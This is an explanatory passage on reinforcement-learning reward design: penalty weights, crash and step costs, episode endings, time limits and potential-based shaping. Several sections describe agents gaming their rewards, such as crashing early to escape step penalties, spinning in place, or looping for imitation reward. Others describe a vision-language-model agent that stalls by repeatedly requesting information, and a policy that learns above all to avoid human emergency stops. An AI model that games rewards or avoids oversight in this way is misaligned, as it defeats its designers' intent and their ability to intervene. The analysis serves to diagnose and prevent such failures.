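The algorithm chooses ηₖ so that the average change stays within εₖ, then fits one new policy to all of these sets of probabilities. If somebody multiplies reward k by 20, Qₖ and ηₖ both become 20 times larger, so the ratio Qₖ/ηₖ stays the same.

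The researchers tested this on a choice between three actions with two objectives. Multiplying the first reward by 20 made a weighted sum choose the best action for the first objective, even though the weights of 0.1 and 0.9 favoured the second, because those weights now acted like 2 and 0.9. MO-MPO's choices didn't change. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run without wasting energy. When the researchers made the energy penalty ten times larger, none of the weighted sums they tried still produced good runners, but MO-MPO did.

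With MO-MPO, the designer can no longer specify how much of one objective to trade for another. A limit on the influence of crashes doesn't mean that one crash is as bad as 100 steps of delay, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that their limits don't correspond directly to any particular set of weights. The method also amplifies differences that don't matter. If a reward for quiet motors varies by only 0.001 between actions, it will barely affect a weighted sum, but MO-MPO will magnify it until its influence reaches the limit. MO-MPO is therefore most attractive when the designer knows roughly which objective should come first but doesn't know how large the rewards will be.

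Part of its advantage came from the separate estimates. When the researchers trained a single network on the summed reward, the humanoid earned a similar task reward but received twice the energy penalty. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot that pushes objects to a target. Learning was unstable and varied widely between runs with one estimate for the summed reward. Separate estimates for groups of terms gave the highest success rate.

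Designers who group terms this way often keep weights as well, which makes a published list of weights even harder to interpret. *SSR* (2026), on a walking humanoid, gives each term a coefficient and then weights the advantages of three groups of terms by 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2. (An advantage is how much better an action did than the average alternative.) So a coefficient of 1.0 in one group can't be compared directly with the same coefficient in another.

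### When the exact weights hardly matter

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* that designers do not have to find the weights very precisely. They trained over 500 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In their main test, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward was a bonus for pressing the right button, minus a penalty for the fingertip's distance from it and, in some runs, a penalty for effort.

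Without the effort penalty, Selder and colleagues got a 100% success rate with every bonus weight they tried, from 0.5 to 100. Larger weights slowed learning, though, and training took 12, 17 and 24 million steps to converge with weights of 8, 50 and 100. The distance weight made hardly any difference either. The values they list for it run from 0.1 to 10, which is two orders of magnitude, although they describe the range as three.

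Success was more sensitive to the weight on the effort penalty. With a bonus weight of 8 and a distance weight of 1, success tended to fall once the effort weight reached 2 or more, depending on how the researchers measured effort. Above 10, the arm failed to do the task under three of the four effort measures. Under one of these it stayed still, and under another it rose without bending.

An arm has to approach a button before it can press it, so the distance penalty and the bonus favour the same movements and their ratio hardly matters. An effort penalty conflicts with both, because the easiest way to avoid effort is not to move. The formula for distance also makes the weights look more comparable than they are. In these tests, the distance penalty can't exceed 0.1 per step at a weight of 1, so the arm has to spend at least 80 steps away from the button for the penalty to cancel one bonus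 of 8.

The effect of a weight also depended on how often the arm could earn the bonus. When following a moving target, the arm earned the bonus on every step it stayed inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8, which had been fine for the button task, made tracking worse. Selder and colleagues suspect this is because the repeated bonus adds up to a much larger total.

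*Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) found a similar pattern in two simulated walking tasks. Varying the weight on one regularising term over three orders of magnitude had little effect, except in one task, where the term began to compete with the task reward at the top of the range.

### When small changes cause failure

Other robotics experiments left much less room for error. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) trained simulated robot arms on four tasks, such as picking up a cube. The reward gave a weight of 0.75 to the task and 0.25 to smooth, economical movement. Agents trained on this sum from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time, while those that learned the task first and then switched to the same sum succeeded 97.6% of the time.

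The second group also earned more of the combined reward, averaging 0.349 against 0.282. As in the earlier curriculum experiments, the weights had made a better policy hard to find. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes the same problem with a much larger collision penalty in a button-pressing task. Agents learned to avoid all contact and earned almost nothing, but agents that began from a successful movement solved the task under the same penalty.

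A weight on success can also be too large. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) combined a reward for success, as judged by a vision-language model, with a dense reward for exploring. A success weight of 1 was too low for a robot learning to open a tap. A weight of 50 worked well for the tap but was unstable and much worse for sliding a plate. Only a weight of 10 did well on both tasks, and it may not suit other tasks, since the comparison covered only two tasks and three weights.

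These results are compatible with those of Selder and colleagues. The exact weights matter little when the terms reward the same behaviour, but they matter more when one term rewards the agent for avoiding movements it needs to try. The conclusion also depends on which weights researchers test. With c = 10, the delivery robot's best route is the same for every k from 0 to 0.5, so researchers who tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 would conclude that the step cost hardly matters, while those who tried 0.4 and 0.6 would conclude the opposite.

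The standard of success also matters. In Selder and colleagues' button-pressing task, any press counted, and some successful agents used the back of the hand. Designers of walking robots usually care about the gait too, and may need to tune many more values to get it right. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite walking rewards with as many as 16 terms and 11 separately chosen values, where poor choices can produce unnatural movement. A single set of weights may not be enough for a whole movement. In *AMOR* (2025), a robot's pirouette needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up the spin, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day.

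If a penalty is blocking exploration, the designer can introduce it gradually instead of searching for a perfect weight. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) left out the penalties for abrupt, fast or tilted flight while a drone was learning to hook and carry objects. They added the penalties later, but applied each one only above a threshold, so the drone never had to give up task reward for ever gentler flight. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raised all its penalties steadily from zero, which made training less sensitive to their exact values. The same coefficients then worked for every robot body in a large generated collection, although the researchers adjusted four of them to improve how the humanoids walked.

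## What do penalties for unsafe or stuck behaviour teach the agent?

A penalty for crashing discourages an agent from attempting the task, while one for delay discourages it from waiting. The effect of each penalty on learning depends on the agent's current skill, because an unskilled agent crashes and runs out of time far more often than a skilled one.

### When a crash penalty makes standing still the best choice

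Suppose the delivery robot has no step cost, so standing still earns 0. If an attempt ends in a crash with probability q, its expected return is

10(1 − q) − cq = 10 − (10 + c)q.

Trying is better than standing still only while the crash rate q is below 10/(10 + c), where c is the crash penalty. This limit is 0.5 at c = 10 and 0.1 at c = 90. With c = 90, a skilled robot that crashes on 2% of its attempts earns 8 on average, while a beginner that crashes on 30% loses 20. The beginner does better by standing still, but then it gets no practice and its crash rate never falls. The yard still has a safe route, so the best policy hasn't changed. The same thing happened to the agents in *Trajectory First* that avoided all contact under a heavy collision penalty.

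A step penalty discourages freezing because it penalises waiting. With k = 0.1, standing still incurs 10 in step penalties, while a ten-step attempt incurs only 1. If any crash comes on the tenth step, the threshold for q becomes (10 + 90k)/(10 + c), so at c = 90 the step penalty raises it from 0.1 to 0.19.

An agent is most likely to freeze when it is penalised but gets no reward for success. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalising how an agent goes about a task while rewarding the outcome, also tested the penalty alone. Task success fell to zero on every random seed, while runs without the penalty kept improving. The paper recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct behaviour, because the agent learns only what to avoid from a penalty. Removing that credit made learning slower and less stable.

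A larger collision penalty may not make the agent keep its distance from danger. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it couldn't sense. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm is one millimetre or ten centimetres from a pillar, so when there is also a penalty for each step, the highest-reward path grazes the surface. The arm's minimum clearance was 9.6 mm, and its safe success rate fell below 10% with the thickest pillars tested. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten seeds.

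Hao got a reliable margin by adding a different term, a penalty that began 8 cm from a pillar and grew as the arm moved closer. Clearance rose to 47.9 mm and safe success stayed above 88% at every pillar thickness, though the paths were about 19% longer. Hao intended the new term to change which policy is best. The margin is a fixed buffer that doesn't adapt to thicker pillars. The result comes from one simulated task, but it shows that an agent learns little about near misses from a penalty that applies only on contact.

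### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Many published driving rewards have the opposite fault of penalising crashes too little. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the reward functions they reviewed, and seven of those gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

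The table shows five of the nine, with rounded returns. The last two passed the test.

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, learning from imitation and then reward | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Separate behaviour and motion planners | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

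The CARLA reward adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 per unit of collision damage, so half a kilometre of driving outweighs a crash. In CIRL, hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100, which a car at 60 km/h earns back in less than two tenths of a second because it gains 60 every tenth of a second. With separate planners, a car that stays parked until time runs out loses thousands of points for being below its target speed.

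(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and the rest of their calculation agrees with that figure.)

These returns depend on assumptions, such as faultless driving up to the crash and a 1 km route where a paper gave no length. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. In all seven, a successful drive still earned more than a crash, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The ranking matters for a car that can't yet finish safely, because it earns more by driving and crashing than by staying parked.

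### How much risk a reward accepts

Passing this test shows only that a certain crash is worse than staying parked. To find how many crashes a reward tolerates, suppose that a fraction p of drives succeed and the rest crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

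p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

For the delivery robot without a step cost, p is c/(10 + c), which is the earlier threshold expressed as a success rate. To turn p into a distance, Knox and colleagues count p/(1 − p) successful drives for each crash, plus the half route driven before the crash itself. For a route of length L,

distance per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × L.

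The intersection reward gives 1 for crossing, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. A four-second crossing therefore scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit scores −1. Driving scores higher on average than waiting if more than 9.1/10.9 (about 83.5%) of attempts succeed, which means that fewer than about one in six can end in a crash. On a route of about 20 metres, that break-even rate is one collision every 0.11 km. The LeTS-Drive reward is stricter, with a break-even rate of one collision every 1.02 km.

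Knox and colleagues compared these figures with accident rates for American drivers. Even the stricter reward would favour letting a policy drive if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. For that estimate, they assumed that alcohol multiplies a young driver's risk by 37. This works out to roughly one collision every 2,000 km for the drunk teenager and one every 75,000 km for a sober one.

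The comparison is rough because the human figures cover collisions reported to police on all kinds of road, while the simulated cars were at junctions or among pedestrians, where collisions per kilometre are presumably more common. But these differences are unlikely to account for all of a 2,000-fold gap.

### The case for mild penalties

The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 for the agent to match even the drunk teenager's record of one collision every 2,000 km. That record is equivalent to one collision in about 100,000 crossings of the intersection, and each successful crossing earns 1.8 more than waiting. With the higher penalty, a learner that crashed once in a thousand crossings would lose about 180 per crossing on average, so it would do far better to wait.

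The main defence of mild penalties, which Knox and colleagues take seriously, is that they keep the agent driving and gathering experience. With a severe penalty, an algorithm could correctly learn that its current driving isn't safe enough and then get stuck in a policy of not moving.

They reply that how lenient the penalty should be depends on the learner's skill, so no single mild weight works throughout training. As driving improves, the weight has to grow to keep discouraging collisions. But the true reward is part of the task definition and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy performs. They suggest fixing the true collision weight first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the agent improves. Another option is to start from a policy that already drives well.

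For the delivery robot without a step cost, such a schedule might look like this.

| Robot's crash rate | Crash penalty c | Highest crash rate at which trying is worthwhile | Expected return of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 67% | 1 |
| 30% | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| 5% | 90 | 10% | 5 |

Trying is worthwhile at every stage, and the final penalty is as strict as the designer wants. If the penalty had been 90 from the start, the first robot would have lost 50 on every attempt.

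Knox and colleagues propose this schedule without testing it. The drone experiments described earlier, which added penalties late, suggest that the approach can work, although those penalties were for rough flight. While penalties are mild, the agent can learn habits that it later has to unlearn. At k = 0.6 and c = 5, the delivery robot's short route returns 4.9 and its safe route returns 4, so the robot would learn the short route first. It would have to switch once c passed 14, but it might no longer be exploring by then.

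### When crashing is cheaper than waiting

A step penalty can keep the robot from freezing, but it can also encourage it to fail quickly. With a step penalty of k = 0.6 and a crash penalty of c = 10, waiting until the episode ends gives a return of −60, while going over the drop immediately gives −10.6. The safe route would give 4, but a robot that has never delivered a parcel hasn't experienced that return. It learns to crash immediately because that is the least bad outcome it has experienced. Its episodes then last only one step, so it doesn't explore the rest of the yard.

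Crashing at once is better than waiting whenever c is less than 99k. At k = 0.1 that boundary is 9.9, so the original crash penalty of 10 is just enough to make waiting better than crashing. At k = 0.6 the crash penalty has to exceed 59.4 to do the same.

In Hao's preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, arms trained without the proximity term learned to collide every time. The calculation predicts this, because the basic reward subtracted the distance to the goal at every step and a collision stopped the losses. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, describe the same incentive in Miniworld Sidewalk, a simulated world where death ends the episode without any other feedback. A small constant penalty for each step the agent stays alive makes ending the episode the best policy there. They instead trained a network on a few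 examples of dangerous situations, and it penalised the agent for approaching similar ones.

Other published weights also allow this problem. In *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation*, Yin, Zhang and Shi (2026) give a four-legged robot that carries large objects a reward of 400 for reaching the goal. The penalties are 50 for getting stuck, 40 for running out of time, 10 for touching an obstacle with its body and 0.5 for each step. Each of the first three penalties comes when the episode ends, so a robot that can't find the goal is penalised least if it bumps into something. But the robot has hardly any reason to freeze, because even a small chance of earning 400 is worth risking a penalty of 10. Yin and colleagues also reward movement towards the goal, so a lost robot has a better option than crashing.

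A penalty on every step can help an agent learn if the agent can't reduce its total penalty by failing early. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gave the car −1 per step and 0 at the goal. The penalty supplied a learning signal on every step, and exploration no longer limited learning. Returning the car to the start at random, the paper's remedy for slow exploration, then made little difference. MountainCar has no drop to go over, so the car can limit its total penalty only by reaching the goal.

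### Penalties for standing still

A designer who sees the robot waiting might add a penalty for every step on which it doesn't move. With a step penalty of k = 0.1 and an idle penalty of 0.5, the penalties for standing still for the whole episode total 60. A robot that steps back and forth receives only the step penalty, which totals 10, so it learns to do that instead and still delivers nothing.

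*Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of idling in a policy trained for Spot, a four-legged robot, to find a place from which it could see a target. The agent rotated in place until time ran out, which could still produce a positive total reward. It received up to 0.2 per step for facing the target, even with a wall in the way, and lost only 0.05 per step. Over 100 steps it could gain a net 15, lose 10 for the timeout and finish with 5.

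The researchers added a penalty of 0.5 for any step on which the robot was within about 9 cm of each of its last three positions. With this penalty, idling reduces the total reward by about 45, but a collision near the start reduces it by only about 10, so the agent loses less by crashing early than by idling. Another term adds 2.5 for each metre of progress towards the best viewpoint, which gives the agent a reason to avoid both.

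Because this penalty compares several positions, it is harder to avoid with small movements than a simple idle penalty. A robot could still avoid it by alternating 10 cm steps with 45-degree turns, which would take it around a small octagon. This reward also discourages circling by subtracting up to 1 per step when the agent faces away from the target, but a designer who copied only the idle penalty would lose that protection.

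One alternative is to penalise every time step and reward only new progress. *GLST* (2026), on robot navigation, uses a constant step penalty to discourage both idling and oscillation, since the penalty applies whether or not the robot moves. The robot earns a progress reward only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before, so stepping back and forth earns nothing. *GLST* acknowledges that a robot in a dead end may still collect all the nearby progress rewards first, even when it can already see that the direction is a poor one.

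Another approach is to cap the penalty. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a vision-language model controls a robot by calling software tools. The model often checked whether the task was complete, found that it wasn't, and then kept requesting information until its budget ran out. The researchers penalised these requests after the first four, but capped the total penalty at half the reward for success. A successful episode therefore always scores higher than a failed one, however much the model stalled. The penalty also gives failures in which the model stalled a lower score than failures in which it kept acting. The algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at a task, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails with the same score. However, a model could avoid the penalty by making a trivial movement after every fourth request.

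Sometimes the agent needs to learn what to do once it is stuck. *PPL* (2025) trained legged robots to move through crawl spaces and found that penalties for collisions rarely taught them to back off and adjust their posture. The researchers added a reward for moving backwards, against the commanded direction, for a limited time after a collision blocked the robot. The robot had no room to adjust if that time was too short, and it followed its commands badly if the time was too long.

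Designers can also end an episode when the robot gets stuck. *PUL-SLAM* (2025), a paper on robots that explore and map a building, ended episodes when the robot failed to move or its map stopped growing. In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, this rule alone saved time but left the map incomplete. Adding a reward that guided exploration improved coverage, so ending stuck episodes evidently doesn't teach the robot where to go. A system with neither the rule nor the reward did worst on every measure.

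*Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) provides the clearest ablation of a stall penalty. It trained an agent to gather information by asking questions, with and without the penalty, and averaged the results over 25 runs. When stalling had no consequence beyond the penalty, the agent did better without it, because the penalty made it explore too cautiously. When stalling ended the episode, the agent failed to solve the task without the penalty.

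In the second result, the explicit penalty probably gave the agent a reason to avoid stalling before it had learned how much reward the rest of the conversation could bring. Ending the episode already punishes an agent that could have earned more by continuing, but an agent early in training has little future reward to lose.

### Endings as hidden reward terms

After an episode ends, the agent receives no more reward, which is equivalent to getting zero on every later step. This is better than continuing if the agent would have lost more reward overall, and worse if it would have earned more. The robot therefore has an incentive to crash, which isn't visible in any of the reward weights, whenever its expected return from continuing is below the crash penalty of −c.

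*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this hidden term in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's examples. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more when D is high. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so extra steps can only add to the total reward, while another, log D, is never positive, so they can only reduce it.

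In an example of the first case, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The two moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, and going back from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal gets about 1.06, so looping earns more than copying the expert.

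Kostrikov and colleagues showed how large this bias is by leaving the discriminator untrained. It gave every action the same score, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it kept collecting rewards as long as it stayed upright. Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the ending instead of automatically setting it to zero. On two tasks for a simulated arm where speed mattered, an agent with the always-positive reward and no correction failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate them.

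Designers of walking robots often use this bias on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives its legged robots a constant reward at every time step to discourage them from ending episodes early and to keep the total reward positive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how strong such a constant can be by training a simulated body with muscles on a reward of 1 per time step minus an effort penalty. Removing the penalty, so that only survival was rewarded, left the survival probability about the same (0.683 against 0.691), which suggests that the constant had already provided most of the achievable incentive to survive.

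The same constant would be harmful in the yard. If the delivery robot earns 0.2 per step for staying undamaged and k is 0.1, it gains a net 0.1 on every step. Delivering on step 10 then returns 11, but delivering on step 100 returns 20, so the best policy is to delay delivery. Unlike rescaling every reward, adding the same number to every step's reward can change which policy is best, because it favours longer or shorter episodes.

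Termination rules also affect how much risk a policy can take and still perform well. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested two controllers under a rule that let agents recover from collisions but imposed a large reward penalty. They explored an average of 20.38 and 19.44 sectors. When a collision stopped an agent permanently, those averages fell to 11.48 and 13.61. The first controller had relied on surviving minor collisions, while the second kept further from obstacles, but this difference had barely shown in their results under the original rule.

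Ending an episode changes what the agent learns and also stops it from gathering more experience, and a designer can separate these two effects. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a collision ends the return used for learning, but the simulated robot continues from where it hit the obstacle until it reaches a set number of collisions. It therefore gets more practice in difficult places. However, the learning target for a collision is still only the penalty and excludes any later rewards, so the agent can still prefer a crash to a long search with a larger total penalty.

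### Time limits

Changing the time limit can change the best policy even if the weights stay the same. At k = 0.1 and c = 10, the delivery robot loses 10 by waiting until the 100-step limit and 10.1 by crashing at once. If the limit is 200 steps, waiting loses 20, so crashing at once is better than waiting. The intersection task also had two limits, 20 seconds for crossings with a clear view and 60 seconds where something blocked the view. With everything else unchanged, the longer limit lowers the return of a parked car from −1 to −3. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked even if the car crashes on about one attempt in three, compared with one in six under the shorter limit.

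*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those used only to make training convenient. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one example, the agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 and land in a trap that gives a penalty of 1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than stay where it is.

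The Queue of Cars task shows how remaining time affects the risk worth taking. A driver has to advance nine places to reach an exit, which gives the only reward. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. There is no crash penalty, so a collision only removes the chance to reach the exit. An agent given the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risks to that time and its distance from the exit, while standard agents settled on various worse strategies that depended only on position.

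Knowing how much time is left in an episode isn't always desirable. In Hopper, an agent that knew when the episode would end learned to throw itself forward in the final moments to gain a little distance, since the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. This strategy makes sense in a race but is useless for a robot that has to keep going. In another experiment, without discounting, an agent that didn't know the time learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

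When a time limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm not treat it as a real ending. The learning target at a real ending includes nothing after the last reward, but at a training limit the algorithm should add its discounted estimate of the rewards that would have followed, which is called *bootstrapping*. A Hopper agent trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

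*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that the same correction matters when a human expert can stop the agent. The researchers first fine-tuned a policy with the added reward set to zero throughout, but treated each emergency stop as a terminal state. The policy learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers then still ended the episode at each stop, but kept the estimated value of the next state in the learning update.

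Bootstrapping removes the artificial ending, but the discount factor still limits the total penalty for a long wait. With γ = 0.99, a robot that waits forever loses k/(1 − γ), or 100k, which is also the undiscounted penalty for waiting until a 100-step limit. With γ = 0.999, it loses 1,000k. At k = 0.1 and c = 10, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the penalty for waiting forever from 10 to 100, while the penalty for crashing at once stays at 10.1.

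## Why do some rewards make an agent learn faster?

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy, yet an agent may need much more experience to learn it with one than with the other. The difference is largest at the beginning of training, before the agent has received any reward.

### The cost of a rare reward

Suppose the delivery robot's safe route is a straight corridor of ten steps, where the robot can only go forwards or backwards. The only reward is for reaching the far end. Until its first delivery, the robot has no reason to prefer either direction, so it picks one at random at each step. If a backward move takes it back one step, and a wall blocks it from going behind the start, it needs 110 steps on average to reach the goal. If every backward move sends it all the way back to the start, it needs 2,046 on average.

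The first figure is the sum of the average number of steps needed to advance from each square. At the start, half of the robot's moves succeed, so it needs 2 steps on average. On any later square, half of its moves succeed and the other half put it back one square, which it has to regain before trying again. If t is the average for a square and u is the average for the square behind it, then t = 1 + ½(u + t), which gives t = u + 2. The ten squares therefore take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 steps, which add up to 110.

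In the second case the robot needs ten correct moves in a row. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps it takes to make n correct moves in a row. It first has to make n − 1 of them. Then it makes one more move, and half the time it has to begin again:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ, which gives Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2.

Since E₁ is 2, the next values are 6, 14 and 30, and E₁₀ is 2,046.

| Corridor length | Wall blocks wrong moves: n(n + 1) | Wrong moves return to start: 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 |
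|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 62 |
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 |

Doubling the corridor from 10 to 20 steps makes the first search about four times as long and the second about a thousand times as long. Tasks where a mistake ends the episode are like the second search, because the agent has to start over.

The first delivery doesn't finish the job. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every step it updates one entry:

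Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves. On the first delivery, only the entry for the last step rises. If the robot walks straight to the goal each time, the increase spreads back one square per delivery and reaches the start on the tenth. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how an agent with sparse reward takes a long time to find any reward and then can't easily tell which of its many actions earned it.

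### Bringing the feedback closer

A shaping reward can remove most of this delay. The designer gives each state a *potential*, Φ, that measures how promising the state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on every step. The next section explains why this form leaves the best policy unchanged. For the robot, Φ can be minus the number of steps left, so it rises from −10 at the start to 0 at the goal. With no discounting, a step forward earns an extra 1 and a step back loses 1, so moving back and forth earns no net shaping reward. With a step penalty of k = 0.1, a step forward earns 0.9 in total and a step back earns −1.1.

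The robot now gets useful feedback on the action it has just taken, instead of ten steps later. It also tends to repeat forward moves, so it spends more time exploring near the goal. It can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead.

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines the *reward horizon* as how far ahead an agent must look from any state on the best path to identify the right first action. At that distance, the returns of competing plans must also differ enough, compared with their random variation, for the agent to tell them apart in a reasonable number of trials. With a reward only at the goal, the horizon at the start of the corridor is 10, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of moves to compare. The shaping reward reduces the horizon to 1, which leaves two sequences to compare.

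Their algorithm tries every plan within the horizon, fixes the best first action and moves on to the next state. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon and depends on the *critical region*, the states that a good policy is likely to visit, rather than on the total number of states. A larger yard around the corridor would therefore not increase the number of episodes needed.

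(When each action can have several outcomes, Laud and DeJong's count of the possible plans looks too low, since a plan needs a choice for every outcome. A higher count would make a short horizon even more valuable.)

Another experiment used ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. With a shaping reward after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. Reaching that distance took 2,700 episodes when the shaping reward came only after every fifth action, 4,500 when it came after every fifteenth, and 7,000 without shaping. The delayed versions gave the average of the missed rewards, not their sum, so they also gave less shaping reward in total, which may have caused some of the slowdown.

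*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the potential of each state equals the best return available from it, the right action earns exactly 0 on average and every other action earns less. At k = 0.1, the best return with d steps left is 10 − 0.1d. A step forward therefore earns −0.1 for the step and +0.1 for the rise in potential, which total 0, while a step back earns −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. This shortens the horizon to one step, because the robot can recognise a mistake from the immediate reward alone.

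A designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task, so Zou and colleagues learn an approximate potential from similar tasks and use it on new ones.

### Shaping as a head start

Potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the estimates with which Q-learning begins. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents. The first receives the shaping reward. The second doesn't, but begins with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. When the two agents have the same experience, the first corrects its estimate by α times

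r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one. With these estimates, the ordinary Q-learning rule gives the same update as the first agent's. The two tables therefore change by the same amount after every step and always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate.

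Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot takes its first step forward. With shaping, the error is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.45. Without shaping but with starting estimates of −10 and −9 for the first two squares, the error is −0.1 − 9 + 10 = 0.9, and the estimate rises from −10 to −9.55. In both cases, the estimate for going forward is now 0.45 higher than the estimate for the action the robot hasn't tried.

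Most exploration rules depend only on such differences. For example, ε-greedy picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a small fraction ε of choices that it makes at random. Under these rules, the two agents choose each action with the same probability. So in tabular Q-learning, this kind of shaping only has the effect of starting the agent with better or worse estimates.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it fails if the potential changes during training. With a neural network, a designer can't easily set a separate starting estimate for every state, so the shaping reward remains a practical way to supply these estimates.

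Wiewiora warns that a potential can slow learning as well as speed it up, because it can raise or lower the agent's initial value estimates. An agent whose estimates start too low may need exponential time to find a goal, while one whose estimates start above the true values needs only polynomial time if actions have predictable effects.

### A reward at the goal or a cost for every step

A designer who wants the shortest path can give 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor below 1, or subtract 1 for every step. If each step discounts the goal reward once, a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ. The discounted step costs add up to −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this equals

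20γⁿ − 20,

so the return under the step cost is 20 times the return under the goal reward, minus 20. Both rank every path in the same order. A ten-step path is worth 0.60 under the goal reward and −8.0 under the step cost, and a twelve-step path is worth 0.54 and −9.2.

The choice of reward can enormously affect how long an agent takes to find the goal. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising each action, or changing the agent's initial value estimates, is enough to make the search tractable. Researchers had thought that an agent with no prior knowledge would need at least exponential time on some of these tasks, even in a deterministic environment.

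Suppose all estimates start at 0. With a goal reward, every update before the first delivery leaves them at 0, so the robot keeps choosing at random. With a step cost, an action's estimate falls below 0 as soon as the robot tries it. Untried actions still have the higher estimate of 0, so the robot tries them next. It may repeat some mistakes as the estimates for familiar squares fall, but it can't wander at random for long. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports, summarising an earlier analysis by Koenig and Simmons, that the number of steps grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

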